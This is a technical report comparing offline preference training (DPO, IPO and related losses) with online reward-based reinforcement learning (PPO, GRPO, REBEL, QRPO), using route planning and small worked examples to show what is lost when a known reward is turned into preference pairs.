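# Offline versus online training when the reward function is known and simulators are cheap

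## Two separate choices: where the data come from and what the learner is told

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions from attempts at a task and a signal of how well they went. Whoever sets up the training has two separate choices to make. The attempts can come from a fixed dataset collected before training (offline training), or the program can keep producing new ones as it learns (online training). The signal can be a number for each attempt, called a reward, or only a judgment of which of two attempts was better, called a preference. Researchers first combined fixed data with preferences for problems where new attempts are hard to get and nobody can write down the reward. People now also use this combination where a program can score any attempt and a simulator can produce new ones with almost no effort.

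Planning delivery routes is such a problem. The planner must choose the order in which a van visits fifty addresses before returning to the depot. A computer can calculate the length of any proposed route in microseconds. But suppose the company trains its planner on a stored file in which each line holds two routes through the same addresses, with the shorter one marked. The planner never tries its own routes during training. It is also never told whether the better route saved 200 metres or 40 kilometres, although whoever made the file must have known both lengths to mark the shorter one.

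*Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) applies preference training to the family of problems that includes route planning. Training language models can involve a close parallel to the stored file. One method compared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, learns from pairs of answers that the starting model wrote. A rule that checks the final answer decides which is better.

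### States, actions and rollouts

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual vocabulary, which also applies to the van. A state is the situation at one step, here the van's location and the addresses that remain. An action is the choice of the next stop. The policy is the rule being trained, nearly always a neural network, which gives a probability to each action in each state. Running the policy from start to finish produces a rollout (often called a trajectory or an episode), here one whole tour. The return is the sum of the rewards along the rollout, sometimes with later rewards counted for less. For the van, it is minus the length of the tour.

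In this report, a reward is known if a program can compute it for any attempt. Examples are the length of a tour, whether a robot arm got the cup onto the shelf, and whether an answer is correct. A simulator is a program that returns what happens after an action. The van's simulator is trivial, since choosing an address puts the van there.

Text generation fits the same scheme. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus the words so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the finished answer as the rollout. The next state is the old text with one token added, so a language model can produce more attempts at a mathematics problem without a separate simulator, though a checker is still needed to tell whether they are correct.

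### The four combinations

Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of training, each with a typical method.

| | Reward: a score for each attempt | Preference: which of two attempts is better |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline: a fixed dataset** | Offline reinforcement learning | DPO |
| **Online: new rollouts during training** | PPO, GRPO | Online DPO |

Offline reinforcement learning uses logged states, actions and rewards to look for the best policy that the log supports. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs as a classification problem, raising the probability of the better attempt relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. PPO and GRPO run the current policy, score the results and make the high-scoring choices more likely. Online DPO keeps DPO's training rule but draws the pairs from the current policy as it changes. *Explicit Preference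 Optimization* (2025) acknowledges recent work suggesting that online preference learning often gives better results, but argues that offline methods still deserve study.

Some well-known systems fall into more than one cell. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to a fixed set of human preferences, then train the policy online against that model's scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) studies another combination, in which a learner starts with stored preferences and then collects real numerical rewards.

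Offline preference training and ordinary online reinforcement learning are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both the data and the signal. If PPO beats DPO by ten points on some benchmark, the gain could come from the fresh rollouts, from the sizes of the scores, or from both, and we can't tell from the comparison alone how much each contributed.

Separating the effects of the two choices takes experiments that change only one of them. *Optimal Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the data fixed and changed what the learner was told. The researchers took recorded movements of simulated robots and gave one learner the true rewards. For a second learner, they cut the recordings into clips of 20 steps, paired the clips, and picked a winner from each pair at random, with better odds for the clip that had earned more reward. They labelled each step of a winning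 clip +1 and each step of a losing clip −1, then ran an ordinary offline algorithm on the labelled data. On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a running robot, the learner with true rewards scored 85.0 and the learner with preferences scored 91.9, a difference within the spread of the runs. On a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the scores were 76.7 and 32.0, a drop of more than half. Xu and colleagues suspect that where preferences worked as well as true rewards, the true rewards held more information than the learner needed.

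*DeepSeekMath* reports the opposite experiment, which keeps the signal the same and changes the source of the data. Both arms fine-tune a small language model on answers that a rule has marked correct. The offline arm uses answers from the starting model, while the online arm keeps sampling from the model as it improves. The two arms performed about equally early in training, but the online arm later did clearly better on both benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the improving model at first writes much the same answers as the starting model, so fresh samples add little until the two models differ more.

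"Off-policy" learning uses attempts produced by some policy other than the current one. It differs from "offline" learning because a program can do it while still collecting data. Many game-playing systems learn from a growing store of their own older rollouts, which makes them both online and off-policy. Semi-online training falls between online and offline training, and updates the policy that generates rollouts only every so many steps. Authors also use "offline" to mean "before deployment". Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write that the program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo trained entirely offline in simulation. In the sense of the table above, that program trained online, because it learned from its own driving until training ended, before the races.

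### How online methods use a reward

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, all rest on one formula. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers in the network, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define and $J(\theta)$ for its expected return. Leaving out discounting, the direction in which to change $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts of }\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

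Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is the return that followed the action minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected return. The update makes actions more likely if they led to better-than-expected returns and less likely if they led to worse ones. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, mostly just estimates this average from a batch of rollouts and takes a step.

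The formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so the reward can be any program that returns a number, such as one that measures the length of a tour or checks a sum. The formula also averages over rollouts of the current policy. Once $\theta$ changes, the old rollouts come from the wrong distribution, so these methods keep generating new ones with the simulator.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which reuses each batch for several updates. PPO "clips" the objective, so that there is no further gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its value when the batch was collected. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping at 20% and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average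 was negative because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task. Those batches were only a few updates old, which gives some idea of the trouble a permanently fixed dataset might cause.

GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the planner produces four tours of 40, 42, 44 and 50 kilometres for one set of addresses. The average is 44, and the advantages are about +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. GRPO is therefore comparative too, and adding ten kilometres to every tour would leave the advantages unchanged. But it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps, whereas a file of preference pairs would record "40 beats 42" and "44 beats 50" in the same way.

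The group average replaces a second network that PPO normally trains to supply the baseline, but this requires more sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more attempts per question than PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The extra sampling is an acceptable tradeoff when checking answers takes little compute.

### Two different goals

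"The best possible policy" can mean two things, and arguments about whether offline preference training reaches it often turn on which one is meant. The plain goal is the highest expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R].$$

The other goal subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy from which training started:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

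KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Researchers currently train on problems with exact checkers both with and without a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains a model on mathematics with rewards from a rule-based checker and no penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with the penalty and a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DPO is designed for the penalised goal.

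The difference can be large. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy that maximises the plain goal is right every time. The policy that maximises the penalised goal is right only about 23% of the time with $\beta=1$, and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. A method can thus solve the penalised problem perfectly and still miss most of the reward, depending on the chosen value of $\beta$.

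The usual reason for the penalty is distrust of the score. In RLHF the score comes from a learned reward model, and a policy that strays too far can find answers that the model overrates. That reason is much weaker when the score is a tour length. (PPO has an optional KL penalty of its own, which is a different thing: it measures the distance from the policy that collected the latest batch, so the anchor moves along with the training.)

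### What a simulator offers

"We have a simulator" can mean that more rollouts are available, that the learner can return to a chosen state and try something else from there, or that every attempt gets an exact score. The van's planner has all three, but other settings can have only some of them. A real robot can produce more rollouts, slowly, but nobody can return it to the exact position it was in partway through a fall. A log of taxi rides with fares contains exact scores but can't produce new rides.

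Most algorithms use a simulator only for rollouts, even though a simulator can usually save its state and reload it later. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) used this ability to let the learner restart from states it had already visited but whose value it was still unsure of. On Deep Sea, a test that gives a reward only after a long run of correct moves, many standard methods that had earned nothing solved the task easily once they could use these resets. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for sparse rewards, a fairly simple learner with resets reached a superhuman score.

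Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner that can reset to visited states needs weaker assumptions about what its network can represent than the best earlier guarantees for online learning required. Theorists also study a stronger kind of access, in which the learner can try any action in any state, visited or not. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, this effectively removes the need to explore. Yin and colleagues point out that such access is often unavailable in practice because the learner may not know which states exist. For example, most arrangements of pixels are not a frame of any game.

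Even ordinary resets can be hard. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) studies simulators with hidden variables that nobody can measure in the real system. To start such a simulator from a situation observed in the world, someone has to guess the values of those variables.

When the rules and the reward are both fully known, finding the best policy is, as Mhammedi and colleagues put it, a purely computational problem and not a statistical one. The planner's program already contains every fact about the van's world, but searching the enormous number of possible orders takes computing time, which is scarce. The company could regenerate all the information in a file of old comparisons, so the file is useful only if it saves some of that time or has some other benefit.

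### Why anyone trains without rollouts or rewards

Offline methods come from settings very unlike one where the reward function is known and simulators are easy to run. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a half-trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals hold years of records of treatments and outcomes. Conversation systems need live people to talk to, which is expensive at scale, and companies already have logs of their human agents. A robot that has learned a dozen kitchen tasks has data from them that might help it learn another. Gazi and colleagues add health apps that send prompts to a user's phone, where a badly timed experiment may lead the person to delete the app.

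Levine and colleagues take the popularity of training robots in simulation as a sign that offline methods were not good enough, since better ones would spare many engineers from building detailed simulators by hand. On that view, engineers would prefer to learn from stored data and use simulators as a substitute, whereas for a delivery van's routes the simulator is the preferred source and stored data is the substitute.

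Preferences address a different problem, the lack of an explicit reward function. A person can often say which of two summaries is better, or which of two robot movements looks more natural, without being able to write a formula for either quality. In the formal setting that Xu and colleagues use, the learner cannot interact with the environment, sees no rewards, and in principle does not know the reward function behind the labels. The company with the stored file works under all of these conditions by choice.

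Training only on a fixed set of preference pairs may still be sensible, depending on measurable quantities. Suppose that a program can compute the reward $R$ of any attempt and that a simulator can produce attempts with negligible compute. One policy learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs labeled using $R$, and another learns online from $R$ itself. How much lower is the first policy's expected reward, and how much of the gap comes from the fixed data and how much from seeing preferences instead of reward values? What does training the first policy this way save or avoid? Under what conditions, if any, can it still reach the highest possible expected reward?

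## What is lost when a known reward is turned into preference pairs

DPO, the standard offline method for preference pairs, could train on the delivery company's file without changes. Its derivation starts from a reward function, but the final loss doesn't contain one. Eliminating the reward requires an assumption about the labels that usually fails when they are computed from an exact reward.

### How DPO gets from a reward to a loss on pairs

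Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to replace the two stages of RLHF with a single one, but kept its penalised goal. Write $x$ for the task (a prompt, or a set of addresses), $y$ for an attempt and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. Now define a policy that takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

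$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra turns the penalised goal for task $x$ into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this goal.

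Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a realistic problem, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible attempt. A van with fifty addresses has about $3\times10^{64}$ possible orders. But the definition of $\pi^*$ can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Two attempts at the same task share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

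$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}\Big/\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the chance that a judge prefers one attempt to another as a sigmoid of the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

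Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward difference with the expression in terms of policies, put the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and choose $\theta$ to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. An attempt's implicit reward is $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\hat r_w$ for the winner $y_w$ of each pair and $\hat r_l$ for the loser $y_l$, the loss is

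$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big].$$

The loss is small when the winner's implicit reward is well above the loser's. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Two tours whose lengths differ by 200 metres therefore get the same weight as two that differ by 40 kilometres.

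DPO can learn how much better one answer is than another only from how often each is preferred. If one answer wins 73% of comparisons, the implied reward gap is 1, and if it wins 95%, the gap is 3. DPO therefore needs labels that are sometimes wrong, and wrong less often when the gap is larger. Human labels have roughly this kind of noise because raters disagree most about close calls. A program that compares two tour lengths always prefers the shorter one, so its labels contain no information about how much shorter it is.

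### Three answers and two kinds of label

Suppose a task has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The reference policy picks each with probability one third, and $\beta=0.5$. The factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, so the penalised optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. B's probability is close to A's because their rewards are close.

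If the labels come from the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B in 52.5% of comparisons, A beats C in 73.1% and B beats C in 71.1%. With unlimited labels, DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards reproduce these percentages, and that policy is the penalised optimum.

If the higher reward always wins, A beats B every time, and the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels perfectly only if the gap between A and B is infinite. The loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, and the same is true of the other two pairs, so all the probability ends up on A. Changing $\beta$ doesn't change this result, because an infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made this argument for any pair in which one attempt always wins, and concluded that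 the KL penalty gets weaker as the labels get closer to deterministic.

For many people with a known reward this is fine, because A is the best answer and a policy that always gives it earns 1.0, while the penalised optimum earns only 0.89. If the company just wants short tours, and the file contains the best tour for every set of addresses, labels that record only which tour is shorter are enough to find it. (A real file won't contain all the best tours, but that is a separate problem.) But on the penalised goal, the policy that always answers A scores 0.45, below the 0.63 of the untouched reference policy. Anyone who chose $\beta$ to keep some variety in the answers, or to stay near a policy they trusted, has lost that control.

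The noise can be added by having the program pick winners at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This works in the limit but wastes a lot of data. Suppose the reward function gives A a reward 0.1 higher than B's. A then wins 52.5% of comparisons, and it takes about 1,600 labels of that one pair to recover even the direction of this known gap at two standard errors from a coin toss.

Real preference datasets also tend to hold one label per pair, and a single label looks deterministic even if it was sampled at random. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed a dataset in which every attempt appears in only one pair and the policy can set the probability of each attempt freely. For any positive $\beta$, every policy that minimises the DPO loss then makes the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's infinite,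 relative to the same ratio under the reference policy. They note that $\beta$ affects only how fast training approaches this end point. In practice, people stop training early, and a network that shares its parameters across many tasks can't fit every label separately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF suffers less from the problem because its reward models tend to underfit, which keeps the estimated reward gaps finite.

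### A fixed margin between winner and loser

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Their objective replaces the reward with the probability that an attempt beats another drawn from a fixed policy $\mu$. A probability can't exceed 1, so deterministic labels no longer produce infinite values and the KL penalty keeps its force. With $\beta$ again for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

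$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The DPO loss keeps falling however large the ratio between winner and loser becomes. IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the logarithm of that ratio and penalises deviations in either direction.

The table below compares the results for A, B and C. The IPO row assumes that the answers in the file were sampled evenly and that the answer with the higher reward is always preferred.

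| Policy, with β = 0.5 | A | B | C | Expected reward | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Penalised optimum, and DPO with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DPO when the higher reward always wins | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| IPO when the higher reward always wins | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

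IPO prevents the collapse but doesn't recover the sizes of the reward gaps. It makes A 1.9 times as likely as B, and B 1.9 times as likely as C, although the first gap in reward is 0.1 and the second is 0.9. These ratios come from how often each answer wins, which depends on what it is compared with. With the same rewards, if C makes up 80% of the answers in the file and A and B 10% each, A and B both win most of their comparisons, and A becomes only 1.2 times as likely as B. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on this dependence, since IPO's solution has an explicit formula in which the sampling of the compared answers appears separately from the reference policy.

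IPO's target is also relative to the reference policy, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the reference policy favours the worse attempt strongly enough, that attempt is still more likely after a perfect fit to the target. For example, the earlier reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time. If there is only one wrong answer and $\beta=0.5$, the target is 1, and the policy that meets it exactly is right only 23% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ the target rises to 5, and the policy that meets it is right 94% of the time.

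*Explicit Preference Optimization* proves a related limit for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference policy is ideal on some tasks and poor on others. Under fairly mild assumptions, if training brings the policy closer to the ideal on the poor tasks, it also moves the policy away from the ideal on the others. These losses push winner and loser apart whether or not the policy needs correcting. The theorem assumes that the ideal policy spreads its probability over several answers, so the limit is a problem for the penalised goal but much less of one for a planner whose ideal is to give the shortest tour every time.

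IPO can also recover the gaps if the label noise suits its loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, work out which noise suits which loss. DPO's logistic loss suits Bradley-Terry labels. A squared loss like IPO's suits labels in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the reward gap, as one half plus half the gap. A would then beat B 55% of the time and C every time. Developers who use human raters have to guess which description is closer to the truth, but a company that computes its own labels can choose the noise to match the loss. On a summarisation task, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than the logistic one. They attribute this to the squared loss's constant curvature, since the logistic loss flattens out as the gap between winner and loser widens.

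### When luck decides the comparison

In the example with A, B and C, each answer always earned the same reward, so the ordering was enough to find the best one. The ordering is no longer enough when chance affects the reward. Suppose action X earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while action Y always earns 1. X's average reward is 4, four times Y's. To label a pair, the program runs each action once in the simulator and marks the one that earned more. Y wins 60% of these comparisons because X usually earns nothing.

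DPO accurately fits the 60% preference for Y. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference policy that chooses X and Y equally often, it learns to choose Y about 69% of the time. Its expected reward is 1.92, compared with 2.5 for the reference policy, so training on correct labels has made the policy worse. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ doesn't help, because the policy then chooses Y 98% of the time. If the true average rewards are used instead, the penalised optimum at $\beta=0.5$ chooses X more than 99% of the time.

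No cleverer algorithm could do better with these labels. Suppose X gave a reward of 2 instead of 10, again with probability 0.4. Its average reward would be 0.8, which would make Y the better choice, but Y would still win 60% of the comparisons. The two datasets would look the same, so a learner could not tell from them whether X's reward is 2 or 10.

Bradley-Terry noise doesn't fix this either if the program applies it to the outcomes of single runs. X would win 56% of the comparisons, because the sigmoid gives nearly the same value for a lead of 9 as for a lead of 5. DPO would then choose X 62% of the time, which favors the right option but is still far from the optimum.

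Because simulator runs take little compute, an easy fix is to run each action several times and compare the averages. With five runs, X loses only if all five give zero reward, which happens 7.8% of the time, so X now wins 92% of the comparisons and DPO at $\beta=0.5$ chooses it 99% of the time. More runs bring the averages closer to the true values, but they also make the labels more deterministic, so $\beta$ loses its effect as it did with A, B and C. To keep the penalty working, the program can estimate the two averages and then sample the label from the Bradley-Terry model, or it can skip the label and train on the difference between the averages.

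The same loss of information can hurt even when the environment is deterministic. A planner's network has a limited size and must handle many sets of addresses. If it can't get every pair right, it should give up a pair that differs by 200 metres before one that differs by 40 kilometres, but a file of winners and losers doesn't record the size of the difference.

### Policies that do not control the outcome

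X and Y also raise a more basic problem than their labels. DPO treats a complete attempt as a single choice and assumes that the policy can move probability freely from any attempt to any other. This assumption holds for text because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, and nothing else affects which answer comes out.

In a stochastic environment, the probability of a rollout also includes the probabilities of the environment's responses, which the policy can't change. The formula for $\pi^*$, applied to whole rollouts, would make "X, with a reward of 10" far more common relative to "X, with a reward of 0", and no policy can do this. The environment's probabilities are the same under the trained and reference policies, so they cancel in DPO's ratio. Both rollouts therefore have the same implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(X)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(X))$,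 even though their actual rewards are 10 and 0.

For this reason, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* extends DPO from single choices to sequences of states and actions only for deterministic environments. The van example qualifies if the reward depends only on the length of the tour, but not if the reward is driving time in unpredictable traffic.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) handles chance by assuming that judges compare decisions rather than results. Judges score each decision by its optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ compared with optimal behaviour, averaged over random outcomes. The probability of preferring one stretch of behaviour to another is a sigmoid of the difference between their summed advantages. For X and Y this difference is 3 however any particular gamble turned out,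 so such a judge prefers X about 95% of the time.

The method uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus, with strength $\alpha$, for keeping the policy random. In that setting the optimal advantage equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Hejna and colleagues can therefore do what Rafailov and colleagues did with rewards, and write the preferences in terms of the policy alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^+_t\mid s^+_t)-\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a^-_t\mid s^-_t)\right)\right].$$

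The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected stretches of behaviour, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences of this kind the method recovers the optimal policy, including in random environments. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched earlier reinforcement-learning methods while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per stretch, it beat them on five of the six tasks.

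Comparing clips by their advantages also works when rewards arrive only at the goal. If two clips of a robot both end before the goal, they have the same total reward, even if the robot moves towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. A person would prefer the first clip, and it would also rank higher by advantage.

Labelling by advantage is less helpful when the labels come from a reward function. A person may recognise a good decision that turned out badly, but a program that adds up rewards only compares results. Calculating the advantage requires knowing how well an optimal policy would do after each action, and training is meant to find that policy. A simulator can estimate the advantage by replaying each choice many times and continuing with the best policy available, but the accuracy of the labels is limited by how close that policy is to optimal.

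### Training on the size of the difference

If the reward is known, the simplest change is to keep its values in the dataset. Several methods do this and leave most of DPO unchanged.

The smallest change replaces each win or loss with a probability, often called a soft label. The program computes $p=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ and trains on both orders, with weight $p$ on the first attempt winning and $1-p$ on the second, instead of drawing a winner at random. This gives the same loss as averaging over infinitely many random labels, so one line in the file replaces the 1,600 comparisons of A and B. Soft labels still lose most of the difference between large gaps. Leads of 10 and 20 give probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998, which produce nearly the same loss.

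Regression avoids the sigmoid altogether. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, go back to the equation in which $Z(x)$ cancels and fit the difference in reward directly:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{t}(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$, and $1/\eta$ corresponds to $\beta$. If the regression is exact, one round gives the penalised optimum, which assigns probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07 to A, B and C. REBEL then makes this the new reference policy, collects new attempts and repeats. Because the reference policy changes each round, the penalty no longer holds the policy near its starting point. Ten exact rounds with $1/\eta=0.5$ would raise A's probability to 0.88. With exact rounds, the shortfall from the best possible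 reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. REBEL's derivation, like DPO's, assumes deterministic transitions.

Gao and colleagues report that REBEL beat PPO, DPO and REINFORCE at summarising with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. REBEL collected fresh attempts in each round and DPO did not, so REBEL's advantage over DPO could come from the richer signal, the newer data, or both.

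Fisch and colleagues use the same kind of regression on a fixed dataset. They first train a reward model on human preferences, then train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in the model's scores. They prove that if the dataset is varied enough, this has the same solution as the usual online RLHF objective. The reward model can score every stored response once, before training, and scoring is much faster than generating new text. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data, especially when they trained against a family of plausible reward models to improve the worst case. They say the weak point is getting a reliable reward model from noisy preferences, a step that is unnecessary when the reward is a tour length.

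Regression on differences still leaves out whether both attempts are good. Suppose the planner usually produces tours of 50 kilometres, and the file pairs a tour of 40 with one of 42. Both are improvements, but a method that compares them tends to make the 42-kilometre tour less likely. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) wanted to train on one attempt at a time, which brings back the problem of $Z(x)$. Estimating it from samples is infeasible in general. They calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards follow a bell curve and $\beta=0.1$.

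Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that $Z$ is known in advance. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's attempts that score no better. Whatever the original rewards looked like, the quantiles of the reference policy's attempts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (as long as exact ties are rare), and so for every task

$$Z=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

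The policy can then fit a definite target for each attempt separately. To find the quantiles, the program samples attempts from the reference policy and scores them before training. More samples give better results. This one-time step suits problems where simulation and scoring take very little compute, and training can stay offline.

A quantile is a ranking, so QRPO also discards some information about reward size. The quantiles for A, B and C are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, evenly spaced, and the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, the same as IPO's with deterministic labels. QRPO adds information about how each attempt ranks against the reference policy. Users who care about the original spacing can transform the quantiles, and $Z$ remains computable.

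Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO, DPO and REBEL on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The starting model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average pass rate of 20.9%. QRPO raised it to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2% and REBEL to 26.1%. They argue that converting pass rates into preferences loses information, and QRPO's lead fits that view. But DPO, which trained only on which program won each pair, came within 2.5 points of QRPO and beat REBEL, which used the actual reward differences. On this task, the details of the loss mattered at least as much as whether the method used the reward values. The chat experiments gave clearer evidence that converting rewards to preferences does harm. DPO's policies developed a bias towards long answers, while QRPO and REBEL, which used the scores directly, showed less of it.

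### When preferences are almost as good as rewards

Some theory also suggests that learning from preferences need not be much harder than learning from rewards. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to run an ordinary reward-based algorithm when only comparisons are available. The procedure fixes one rollout as a reference and keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new rollout, the procedure checks whether these functions all give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value. Otherwise, it compares the new rollout with the reference many times and applies the inverse sigmoid to the new rollout's share of wins to estimate the difference in reward.

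The resulting theorem says that the learner needs exactly as many rollouts as it would with true rewards, provided that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward. The number of comparisons is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\kappa^2 g^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, $g$ is the error that the algorithm tolerates, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into win probabilities. This number doesn't grow with the number of rollouts.

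The theorem requires that the learner know the curve and that the curve not be flat anywhere in the relevant range. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even when there are only two candidates for it. They prove the same for labels without noise, where the higher reward always wins, because that curve is flat everywhere except at a tie. The two worlds where X's reward is 10 or 2 show how this can happen. A nearly flat curve makes the factor $1/\kappa^2$ large. For the Bradley-Terry model, this factor is about 26 if reward gaps go up to 1 and about 490 million if they go up to 10. Dividing all rewards by ten before labelling would avoid the huge factor, but it would also make close pairs even harder to tell apart.

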